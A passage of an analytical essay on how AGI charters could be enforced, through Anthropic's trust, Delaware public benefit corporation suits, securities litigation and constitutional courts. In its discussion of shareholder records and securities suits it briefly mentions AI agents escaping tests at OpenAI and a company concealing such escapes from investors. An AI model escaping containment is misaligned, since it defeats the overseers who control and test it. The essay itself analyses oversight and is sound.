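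Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. In February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to Zinner. On April 14, well over a year before the deadline, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, quotes the company's statement that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board".

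Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust (Hastings, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official) and three others, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had not filled Kreps's seat by October 7, so Dario Amodei, whom the trust's directors were supposed to oversee, held the casting vote for more than four months.

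There may have been a good reason for the delay, since few people are qualified to direct a company preparing for the largest IPO in history, and some who are will have conflicts of interest. Still, the trustees left a quarter of their main power unused. The October filing describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", which includes an empty seat.

The trust has also had trouble keeping trustees. Of the first five, only Shah remained when Anthropic filed to go public. Paul Christiano, one of those who left, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new colleagues by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. The committee can't veto their choice, but the notice gives the company a chance to object. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, is a member of the committee. Nasdaq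 normally expects such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of the board. The trust's control over board elections qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, which allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee and former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he had been lenient as a trustee. But a rule against owning shares does little to keep trustees independent if they can hope for a senior job at the company. Anthropic could remove that temptation by barring them from working there for a few years after they leave the trust.

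### The trust and the promise to pause

The best test of the trust so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. The promise had been part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's main safety document. Anthropic replaced the promise with safety plans that do not bind the company in the same way.

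Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved changes in consultation with the trust, so the trustees had a right to give their opinion but could not block the decision. They do not seem to have commented publicly on the change, and no public account exists of what they advised. They may have agreed with it, or objected and lost. Their directors did not make up a majority of the board until April.

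There is a reasonable case for agreeing. If Anthropic stopped alone while less careful companies carried on, it would lose its influence over the technology's development, and the world might be no safer. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A trust whose duty is to balance interests could accept the argument against stopping alone in good faith.

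The trust's public silence is harder to defend. California's attorney general has to file a public complaint to sue, and a donor's evidence becomes public at trial. The trust works by giving private advice and choosing directors, so outsiders cannot tell whether it persuaded Anthropic to keep some safeguards or approved whatever management proposed. The trustees could fix much of this by publishing a short statement whenever the company weakens a safety commitment, and nothing in the trust's published purpose prevents them from doing so.

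A trust like Anthropic's would also struggle to make OpenAI keep its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it. The trustees could not order the company to help anyone. They would have to find four directors willing to give a competitor researchers or chips, and then hope that the founders and employees, whose fortunes depended on the company, did not join together to overrule the trustees. Large stockholders might also sue, arguing that the trustees had failed to balance competing interests by arranging such a gift.

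The trustees would have a better chance if they acted years earlier. They could ask every board candidate whether they would honour the promise, and elect only those who convincingly said yes. These directors would already be in place when a rival pulled close, and the founders would have to attack the trust over a decision the directors had already announced.

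## Shareholder suits under Delaware's public benefit corporation law

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who neglect the company's mission, but only shareholders can realistically take those directors to court for it. Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and its law on these companies governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm. A shareholder who thinks the directors have sacrificed safety for profit can sue them in the state's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes without a jury. But most shareholders bought their stock to make money, so they have little reason to bring such a suit.

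### What directors owe, and to whom

The rules are in a few sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Under the balancing requirement in Section 365(a), the board must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The section assigns no weights, so a board that cared ten times as much about revenue as about safety could still argue that it had balanced the two.

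Members of the public cannot sue directors for failing to balance interests, even if the company exists for the public's benefit. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the damage from July's break-in, as any victim could, but it could not sue OpenAI's directors for giving Hugging Face's interests too little weight.

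Section 365(b) also protects directors from their own shareholders. Its safe harbour defeats a claim if the directors' decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, compare it to the long-standing business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess honest directors. A judge therefore examines how the directors reached a decision and leaves its merits almost entirely to them.

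Section 365(c) limits directors' liability for damages if they fall outside the safe harbour. A Delaware company's certificate can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless the director has a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. A judge could still order the company to change course.

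A director's ownership of the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Dario and Daniela Amodei could vote for an early model release that raised the value of their shares and still count as disinterested. A director who holds a private stake in a supplier, as Adam D'Angelo does in Cerebras, would be easier to challenge over a contract with that supplier.

Under section 366, the board must report to shareholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an overall assessment. The board picks both the objectives and the standards, so an AI company could make it a goal to publish more safety research and truthfully report success in a year when it also released a dangerous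 model. The company doesn't have to publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Section 367 sets a minimum holding for anyone who sues to enforce the balancing requirement. Plaintiffs can pool their shares to reach it. In an unlisted company they need 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. In a company on a national stock exchange they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If a listed company has *S* shares outstanding at a price of *P* dollars, the number they need is

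*N* = the smaller of 0.02 × *S* and 2,000,000 ÷ *P*.

OpenAI is unlisted, and investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, so the plaintiffs would need to own about $17 billion of its stock. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation could each meet that threshold alone. Employees might meet it together, but a group of small investors could not.

Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, so the threshold for suing it is $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. If OpenAI listed at its March valuation, the threshold for suing it would fall from $17 billion to $2 million. The coalition of more than 50 groups that urged California's attorney general to revisit OpenAI's restructuring could then qualify if each member bought $40,000 of stock.

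Campaigners who want to sue over a breach would have to buy stock before it happens. Suits against directors are usually derivative, which means that the shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Section 367 leaves the other rules for such suits in place, including section 327, which requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision. Derivative plaintiffs must also ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that asking would be pointless.

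Listing therefore lets many more people through the courthouse door, but they still have to get past the safe harbour.

### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

No Delaware judge had ruled on the duties of a PBC's directors until July 29, 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower's loan agreements required it to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short.

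Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and about a quarter of its stock. The day before the deadline, they offered $20 million on condition that they could convert their debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round in 2021. Conversion would cut the other shareholders' combined stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

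MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no ties to the lenders. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. The adviser looked for better offers but gave bidders only nine days. The plaintiffs alleged that the adviser turned away existing shareholders who offered to raise the same $20 million. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, which the chief executive and a company lawyer had also recommended. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without holding a shareholder vote.

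Holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued that August. In an ordinary Delaware company, they could have relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 ruling that directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected that duty for public benefit corporations in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), reasoning that directors cannot make price their only goal and also balance it against other interests.

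The safe harbour decided the case. The shareholders had to allege facts showing that the committee fell outside it, and they had conceded that its members were disinterested. They alleged that the search for other financing was inadequate, but this complaint concerned only their own financial interests. They alleged nothing about whether the committee had informed itself about the students or the mission. When they argued in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing, Cook replied that they could not add to their complaint that way and had offered no facts to support the claim. They also could not show that no sensible person would have approved the deal, because MPower had received money it badly needed.

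He dismissed the case before trial and did not let the shareholders refile it. Their claim that the lenders had helped the directors breach their duties also failed, because the safe harbour treats those duties as satisfied. The safe harbour could also protect an investor who pressed an AI company's board to drop a safety measure, provided the board met the safe harbour's conditions.

The shareholders' complaint was easy for the directors to defend against. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it mentioned "public benefit" only once, to describe the type of company MPower was. Cooley, another law firm, notes that MPower never had to prove it had balanced competing interests. The shareholders, who were the first people to use PBC law against directors, were investors who wanted a better price. A plaintiff who cared about the mission could have drafted a better complaint.

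They also sued late, more than four months after the committee approved the deal, and Cook refused to fast-track the case. By the time he ruled, almost a year later, the date for converting the debt had passed.

### What the ruling leaves open

Cook did not decide whether judges should review the sale of a PBC more strictly than its everyday decisions. He suggested that a judge might ask whether the directors' balancing was within a reasonable range, a test he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". He also left open whether directors must have been close to reckless to count as uninformed, or whether unreasonable efforts to learn the facts are enough.

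For an AGI charter, it matters more which interests the directors have to look into. Cook wrote that plaintiffs must allege a failure to become informed "as to the three interests". Morrison Foerster thinks his reasoning suggests that a director could avoid liability by showing that he or she considered any one of them. On that reading, a board that studied a model's revenue forecast and never asked about its safety tests would be protected. This would remove most of the balancing requirement. Cook did not need to go that far, because the MPower shareholders had said nothing about two of the interests.

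He thought directors who made no attempt to balance could conceivably have acted in bad faith, but he observed that section 365(c) seems to rule this out when they have no conflict of interest. A higher court could disagree with him on any of these points. He also had no reason to consider a rule like OpenAI's, under which only the mission counts in safety decisions. A shareholder might argue that such decisions involve no balancing and so fall outside the safe harbour.

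The ruling helps directors who want to keep to a charter. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. A PBC's directors can reject the highest bidder if they expect it to be careless with the technology. Shareholders who wanted the money could sue, but the safe harbour would probably protect the directors.

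PBC law thus gives directors considerable freedom to put safety first and almost as much freedom not to. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) says the form is "not a free pass" and advises directors to keep a clear record that they considered the relevant interests, but careful directors can do that without changing their decision.

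### What documents shareholders can demand

Cook twice criticised the MPower plaintiffs for not using section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records. Section 220 sets no minimum holding, so someone with one Anthropic share can ask for documents, although suing over what they contain requires $2 million of stock.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. They can normally get the certificate and bylaws, recent financial statements, directors' independence questionnaires, minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials directors received for decisions they took. To get anything else, such as emails, they must show a compelling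 need and convince a judge with clear evidence that those documents are essential. The company can also insist that shareholders keep the records confidential.

Cooley expects shareholders to demand records before they sue, and expects board minutes to be the main evidence. Minutes would show whether Anthropic's board discussed a model's dangers before approving its release, but rarely what happened in the laboratory. OpenAI's minutes from May and June 2026, for example, may not mention the agents' first escapes. Shareholders usually learn at most what the board learned, some months later.

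Board minutes that don't mention a risk can still be useful evidence. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, public pension funds from New York and Colorado obtained hundreds of thousands of pages from the company under the old version of section 220. They argued that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about it. In 2021 a Delaware judge let their suit go ahead, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience.

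The pension funds that sued Boeing's directors accused them of making no good-faith effort to monitor a vital risk. A similar claim against an AI company's directors might not count as a suit "to enforce the balancing requirement", so it might avoid both the 2% threshold and the safe harbour. It would be hard to win if the board had set up a safety committee, even if that committee was poorly informed. Under the 2025 rules, the pension funds would probably have had far fewer documents to support their case against Boeing's directors.

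A listed company also has to tell investors a good deal even if no shareholder demands it. Gadinis expects going public to produce much more information about Anthropic, partly because investors will keep asking questions. But that information is meant for people who might lose money. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

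### Why shareholders may gain from a breach

Suppose Anthropic's board could delay a model by three months to finish its safety tests, at a cost of several billion dollars in revenue. Shareholders would bear all of that cost, while the benefit of a safer model would be spread over everyone. A shareholder interested only in money would want the model released without the delay, unless it was likely to do enough damage to hurt the company itself.

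*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a *Harvard Law Review* survey, discusses "amoral drift", in which pressure over the stock price pushes managers to give up social aims. This can happen without anyone deciding to abandon the mission, because each missed forecast makes the next safety delay harder to defend. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. An investor could ask about this to protect that authority or to make sure nobody uses it.

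Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as a bet on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, and as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. People who bought shares on that basis are unlikely to sue the company for moving too fast.

There is a case for having shareholders as guardians, because they have money at risk and so have a reason to avoid quarrels that destroy the company. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticize arrangements that let people override investors for the sake of a mission. Fortune counts only three companies that have tried this, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and calls one of the three a "spectacular failure". But the same incentive makes shareholders careful to protect the company's value, and an AGI charter may require the company to sacrifice that value.

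### Whether a few mission-minded holders are enough

The argument for shareholder suits is that one plaintiff can bring a case even if most shareholders do not care. Once the company is publicly traded, almost any foundation, union or pension fund can afford to be that plaintiff. The pension funds that sued over Boeing did not need the approval of its other investors. An employee with $2 million of stock could also sue, and would know far more about the company's models than an outsider.

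Some large holders also have reasons to care about more than the share price. Besides its founders' pledges, Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, Ortutay reports. Big index funds own shares in nearly every listed company, so an AI disaster elsewhere in the economy would cost them more than a fast release could earn. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against Meta's directors that rested on this idea, because directors of an ordinary company serve its shareholders only as owners of that company. The argument would have a better chance against a PBC's directors, who have to consider the people the company harms.

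None of this gets a plaintiff past the safe harbour, and holding $2 million of stock gives a shareholder no influence over how the directors vote. In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the stock, by persuading large investors that a better climate strategy would be profitable. Nobody could do the same at Anthropic against the founders' wishes, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote.

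Charitable shareholders also have mixed motives, because a foundation that plans to sell its stock to pay for vaccines can do more good if the price is high. Lawyers have little incentive to help, because they usually take shareholder cases for a share of any money recovered, and section 365(c) removes most of the damages. A mission-minded plaintiff would probably have to pay for the suit and could hope for only a court order.

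A few such holders are therefore useful for obtaining documents, asking difficult questions and challenging a board that clearly failed to inform itself before deciding. They can do little about directors who hear the safety case, record that they heard it and still put profit first.

### Suits for misleading investors

Federal securities law lets people who bought stock sue a company over materially false or misleading statements, and one investor can represent thousands of others in a class action. If the statement was in the filing for a public offering, investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The law has no 2% threshold for these suits and no safe harbour for balancing.

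Buyers in an offering can claim the amount by which the share price falls below what they paid, minus any part of the drop that had other causes. If the price of the 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's offering dropped from $83 to $63 because the filing had concealed a serious safety failure, the buyers could claim up to about $22.5 billion, far more than any likely penalty under SB 53.

The warnings in Anthropic's filing would help it in such a case, because investors who received them could hardly claim they weren't told AI was dangerous. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

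But a general warning may not protect a company if the event it describes as possible has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Facebook for this. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. An AI company that told investors its agents might escape from a test, knowing that some already had, would face the same argument.

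Securities suits are the better way to punish a lie about safety. They are less effective for enforcing a charter, because a company can break its promises without lying. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, so investors who bought afterwards cannot complain that it hid the change. Companies can also avoid these suits by promising less. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in its filing how much it would give up for safety, which leaves investors with fewer commitments to hold it to. Vague ideals are also hard to enforce in court. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding.

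The suits also depend on the share price falling. If a company secretly skipped its safety tests, won the race to AGI and became far more valuable, its investors would have no loss to claim. Damages go to investors rather than to the people the technology harmed, and the company's current shareholders bear much of the cost. Federal law normally keeps plaintiffs from demanding internal documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the case, so they have to establish much of the deception from public sources.

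### Shareholders and the promise to stop and assist

A shareholder suing to make OpenAI keep its promise to stop and assist a rival would first need allies with about $17 billion of stock. The board could defend itself with the minutes of one well-prepared meeting at which unconflicted directors considered the rival, doubted that it was "value-aligned" and decided to continue OpenAI's own work. A securities suit would not help either, because keeping the promise would be more likely to lower OpenAI's share price than breaking it.

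PBC law would be more useful to directors who wanted to keep the promise. Investors would certainly sue if OpenAI stopped competing, and the directors could rely on the safe harbour to defend a decision that cost shareholders billions. They would have to be careful about how they helped a competitor, because giving it chips for nothing comes close to the waste Cook described, in which a company gets "nothing whatsoever for what it gave". The directors could reply that OpenAI had received progress towards its mission, but they would be safer if they negotiated something in return, such as a share of the rival's revenue or a say in its safety tests.

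## Constitutional courts whose rulings were obeyed or ignored

Delaware's judges leave most choices between safety and profit to a company's directors. A constitutional court has a stronger mandate, because it can strike down laws and government decisions that conflict with the constitution.

No constitutional court enforces an AGI charter today, but one could. A constitution already limits what a government does, so a government that built AGI would be subject to the court from the start. A legislature could also write a private project's charter into a statute, or into the constitution, and let the court rule on breaches. A statute is easier to pass than a constitutional amendment, but the next majority can repeal it.

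Someone would still have to bring the case, because these courts normally rule only when asked. The *Opinion on the Act on the Constitutional Tribunal* (2016), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, lists who can ask in Poland. They include the president, the prime minister, minorities in parliament, the ombudsman, local governments, trade unions and churches. An AGI charter could give the same right to people who see inside the project, such as embedded assessors. In Colombia, the Constitutional Court has to review any law that calls a referendum on the constitution, even if nobody complains. A legislature could likewise require the court to review every proposed change to an AGI charter.

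The court also needs other people to supply the evidence and carry out its orders. In 1788 Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 78* that judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". The executive controls the armed forces and the legislature controls spending, so a court needs the executive's help to enforce its rulings. Hamilton wanted to reassure New Yorkers who feared that judges would become too powerful, and he argued that such a weak branch needed judges with permanent posts. Job security may make judges more willing to rule against a president, but the president can still ignore the ruling.

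### Colombia and South Korea

In 2009 Colombia's Congress passed a law calling a referendum on whether a president who had already won twice could run a third time. Álvaro Uribe, then in his second term, would have been the first to benefit. On February 26, 2010, three months before the presidential election, the Constitutional Court struck the law down by seven votes to two.

The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010) lists mostly procedural faults in the planned referendum on a third presidential term. The campaign for the referendum had spent more than six times the legal limit and accepted donations up to nearly thirty times the permitted size. Citizens had signed a petition to allow a third term after a gap, but Congress had changed the proposal to allow an immediate one. The judges added that Congress may amend the constitution but not replace it, and that this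 amendment would upset the separation of powers.

Uribe said he accepted and respected the ruling, according to RNZ. He might have won a fight over it, since his approval ratings had stayed high throughout his presidency (AS/COA, *Colombian Court Blocks Third Term for Uribe*). Botero (2010), in *Flash Report*, stressed that the ruling looked obvious only in retrospect. Uribe had to leave office, but his former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won the election, so his allies stayed in power.

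In 2025, South Korea's Constitutional Court removed a president who had sent troops to parliament. Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, but lawmakers got into parliament and voted to end it, and he gave way after six hours. The National Assembly impeached him on December 14, which suspended him from office while the court decided whether to remove him. The case involved 11 hearings and 16 witnesses and took 111 days from filing to judgment (Hong, 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). All eight sitting justices voted for removal on April 4, 2025. The presidential office lowered its phoenix flag 20 minutes later (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*).

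The court had nearly been unable to decide. Removal takes six votes, and in December only six of the nine seats were filled. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint three justices chosen by the Assembly, which then impeached him as well. Four justices later found that he had acted unconstitutionally, though the court reinstated him (JURIST, *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president*, 2025). Han's stand-in appointed two of the three. In late February the court ruled that the stand-in was violating the Assembly's rights by not appointing the third, but the seat stayed empty for nearly six more weeks.

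### Russia, Niger, Hungary and Poland

The authorities mostly obeyed Russia's Constitutional Court at first. In the first half of 1992 it ruled against them in six cases and they complied in five, according to Hawn and Uvarov in *Russia's Lost Guardian*. President Boris Yeltsin was furious when the court stopped him from merging the police with other security forces, but he complied. The region of Tatarstan held a referendum that the court had forbidden.

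The court then joined Yeltsin's quarrel with parliament. In March 1993 its chairman, Valery Zorkin, accused him of attempting a coup, and the judges opened a case based on a televised speech and a decree that Yeltsin had not yet signed (The Moscow Times' *Zorkin Attacks President, Court Initiates Hearing on Yeltsin's Rule* (1993)). On September 21 Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree. The court ruled that he had broken the constitution and could face impeachment. Four judges dissented, one of them objecting that nobody had formally asked the court to rule. Two weeks later the army shelled the parliament building. Yeltsin suspended the court, saying it had "played a negative and collaborationist role" in the violence (Ceefax's *Yeltsin Suspends Russian Court* (1993)). A 1994 law let it reopen without the power to start cases itself.

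In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja wanted a referendum in 2009 on a new constitution that would let him stay beyond his second and last term. The Constitutional Court twice found the plan unconstitutional. The rulings did not stop him, although soon after the second one, ICONnect's *Niger Constitutional Court stands firm* had raised the possibility that this was a rare case of a court restraining a power-hungry leader. Tandja had already dissolved parliament, and in late June he took emergency powers and dissolved the court too. Eight ministers from a party that had backed him for a decade had resigned in protest, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Niger leader moves to dissolve Constitutional Court* (2009). The army promised to stay neutral, as reported in JURIST's *Niger opposition leader claims presidential dissolution of high court is 'coup'* (2009), and Tandja held his referendum in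 August. Soldiers overthrew him the following February and put the dismissed head of the court in charge of a new one.

Hungary's government never had to disobey its Constitutional Court openly, because the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and could change the constitution alone. On October 26 that year, the court struck down a 98% tax on large severance payments in the public sector, and Fidesz proposed the same day to cut the court's powers. The tax raised little money, but Political Capital's *Constitutional Court Curtailed* explains that the ruling was a sign the court might also block new business taxes and the diversion of private pension contributions, which the government needed to meet its deficit targets.

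In November Hungary's parliament passed almost the same tax again, this time backdated to 2005. It also barred the court from reviewing budget laws except for violations of a few principles, such as human dignity. The Warsaw research centre OSW reports that 261 of the 386 members voted for the restriction. In 2011 the judges used their remaining powers to annul the backdating, according to *Hungary*, by the law firm CMS. Two years later Fidesz amended the constitution to include several provisions that the court had struck down. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, called this unacceptable.

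Poland's Law and Justice party lacked the votes to do that. It won 235 of 460 seats in October 2015, just after the outgoing majority had elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, two of them to seats that would fall vacant only during the new parliament's term. *The Constitutional Crisis in Poland 2015-2016* (Szuleka, Wolny and Szwed, 2016) records that on November 30 the tribunal told parliament to elect nobody until it had ruled. Parliament elected five judges of its own on December 2, and the president started swearing them in that night. The tribunal gave its judgment the next day.

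A Polish law passed in December 2015 required 13 of the constitutional tribunal's 15 judges to sit in important cases and two-thirds of them to agree. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal (2016) struck it down on March 9 with twelve judges on the bench. The constitution requires immediate publication of the tribunal's judgments, but the prime minister's office refused to print this one. Its officials told the Venice Commission that the judgment lacked 13 signatures, the number required by the law it had just struck down. The Supreme Court's judges declared the tribunal's unpublished judgments binding, and the top administrative court applied one in August. The official journal printed the March judgment more than two years late, when judges chosen by the governing party controlled the tribunal. Its entry, Dziennik Ustaw's *Wyrok Trybunału Konstytucyjnego z dnia 9 marca 2016 r* (2018), labels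 the judgment as issued in breach of the law.

### Who held the force and the money

| Case | Who held the force | Who held the money | Whose cooperation the court needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 2010 | Uribe | Uribe's government and a Congress that had backed the referendum | Election officials, who had to hold no referendum |
| South Korea, 2025 | The acting president, since Yoon had lost command on impeachment | The government, with budgets from an opposition-led Assembly | Officials and soldiers, who had to stop treating Yoon as president |
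| Russia, 1993 | Yeltsin, once the generals agreed to act | Yeltsin's government and parliament, in dispute | The army, which had to refuse to enforce the decree |
| Niger, 2009 | Tandja, while the army stayed neutral | Tandja's government | Officials, who had to refuse to run the referendum |
| Hungary, 2010 | The government | The government and its two-thirds majority | Parliament, which had to leave the court's powers alone |
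| Poland, 2016 | The government | The government and its majority | The prime minister's office, which had to print the judgment |

None of these courts had its own force or money. The Polish tribunal has since struck down cuts to its own 2025 budget, and The European Conservative's *Polish Court Opposed by PM Strikes Down Cuts to Its Budget* expected the government to ignore that ruling too. But Uribe had as much power as Tandja and left office when the judges told him to, so a leader's power can't be the only thing that determines whether a court is obeyed.

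Whether a ruling was obeyed depended partly on what the losing side had to do to defy it. Colombia's President Uribe would have needed thousands of officials to run an illegal vote. Poland's government only had to leave a ruling unpublished, and South Korea's acting president only had to leave an appointment unsigned. It is easier to ignore a court by doing nothing than by giving orders that other people may refuse, though Niger's President Tandja did find enough people to run his vote.

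### Courts as insurance

Tom Ginsburg argued in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) that politicians who control the army still accept a court because they may lose the next election and want it to protect them in opposition. Matthew Stephenson, also in 2003, used this idea to explain why governments go on obeying courts. Hamilton had hinted at it when he warned that someone who gains from an injustice today may be its victim tomorrow.

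Suppose a ruling costs the government *c*. Let *p* be the chance that it later loses power, and *B* the value of the court's protection if it does. If defying the court would destroy that protection, the government has a reason to obey when

*p* × *B* > *c*.

South Korea fits this explanation well. Its two main camps have taken turns in the presidency for decades, and some of Yoon's own party voted to impeach him. Colombia fits too, since Uribe's allies expected to compete in many more elections. Tandja was 71 and wanted to stay in office, so he had little use for a court that would protect him in opposition. Yeltsin's supporters feared that a nationalist victory would end the new order, and they didn't expect a court to save them from that.

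In 2013 Fidesz barred Hungary's Constitutional Court from judging the content of constitutional amendments, as though the party would never need the court's protection. In April 2026 it lost the election to Péter Magyar's party, which won a two-thirds majority of its own. In July the new majority amended the constitution to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz lawmakers had elected, and he stepped down after the vote (The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026)). It also removed the Constitutional Court's president, Péter Polt. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, treats the removals as a dangerous way to restore democracy. Fidesz asked the court to stop the amendment, and in August the judges replied that they had no power to rule on it, according to Novinky's *Ústavní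 soud dal Magyarovi zelenou, když odmítl stížnosti Orbánovy strany* (2026).

Poland is harder to explain because power had changed hands in 2005, 2007 and 2015, so each side had reason to expect defeat one day. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, and Donald Tusk's government now refuses to publish the rulings of a tribunal filled with its predecessor's judges. More than 40 rulings have gone unpublished, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026). The tribunal held in September 2025 that its rulings apply even if the government doesn't publish them (Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court rules against government's practice of not publishing its rulings* (2025)). In July 2026 it ruled that a regulation allowing the registration of foreign same-sex marriages was unconstitutional, and a minister dismissed the court as "the illegal Constitutional Tribunal", according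 to Notes from Poland's *Polish court finds regulation allowing foreign same-sex marriage registration unconstitutional* (2026).

Stephenson's version can explain this, because he thought governments would obey only a court whose rulings were moderate. No party values a court as insurance if a rival controls it. In 2015 the outgoing majority tried to insure itself by choosing two more judges than it was entitled to, which gave its successors an excuse to reject the whole tribunal.

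An AGI project could make *p* very small. A government that expected its AI systems to keep it in power permanently would have no reason to insure against being in opposition, and neither would a company with a decisive strategic advantage.

### Public support and visible defiance

Georg Vanberg argued in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005) that a government obeys a constitutional court if the public supports the court and would notice defiance. If the subject is too complicated for most people to follow, politicians can quietly get round a ruling, as Germany's parties repeatedly did with rulings on their own public funding. Judges who expect this become more cautious.

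South Koreans had watched on television as soldiers tried to enter parliament. They were divided over what should happen to Yoon, and some of his supporters stormed a courthouse, but if he had stayed in office after the ruling, everyone would have known. Uribe's name on a ballot paper would have been just as obvious. In Hungary, by contrast, few people were likely to march for the court's right to review budget laws, particularly after it had defended large severance payments.

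Other cases show that visibility is not enough. Yeltsin defied the court openly, but most voters had backed him in a referendum five months earlier. Thousands of Poles demonstrated for the tribunal, and Law and Justice still won the next election. In Niger many people objected, including trade unions and Tandja's former allies, but they had no peaceful way to punish the breach. Tandja had dissolved parliament, and a July decree let the head of the media regulator punish critical newspapers without consulting colleagues, according to CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2009* (2010).

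Six famous confrontations can't settle which theory is right. They also make courts look weaker than they are because, as ICONnect pointed out, a government that fears a strong court may drop an illegal plan before anyone hears of it. But the cases suggest that rulings are most likely to be obeyed when the public can recognise a breach and the losing side still expects to need a court in future.

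### An order that nobody can see being broken

A secret, highly technical project is unlikely to meet either condition. If a court ordered a laboratory to stop training a model, the public would not see whether it had obeyed. Engineers could continue under another project name or argue that the new run was a different model, and the public would have to decide which of two sets of experts to believe. Under Vanberg's theory, judges would anticipate this and avoid giving such orders.

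The court would therefore need its own inspectors, with a right to enter the laboratory and a duty to report in public. It would also do better to forbid activities that require many people's help and that outsiders can check. If it forbids a new data centre, for example, officials can withhold the permit and anyone can see whether building has started. Outsiders can't see whether the project is obeying an order to train models more carefully.

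Outside guardians would also have little time to act. The South Korean judges took almost four months to rule, and Colombia's law stood for more than five months before the court struck it down. Interim orders are faster, but Poland's parliament ignored one within two days. Russia's judges moved very quickly in March 1993, and their haste made them look like Yeltsin's opponents.

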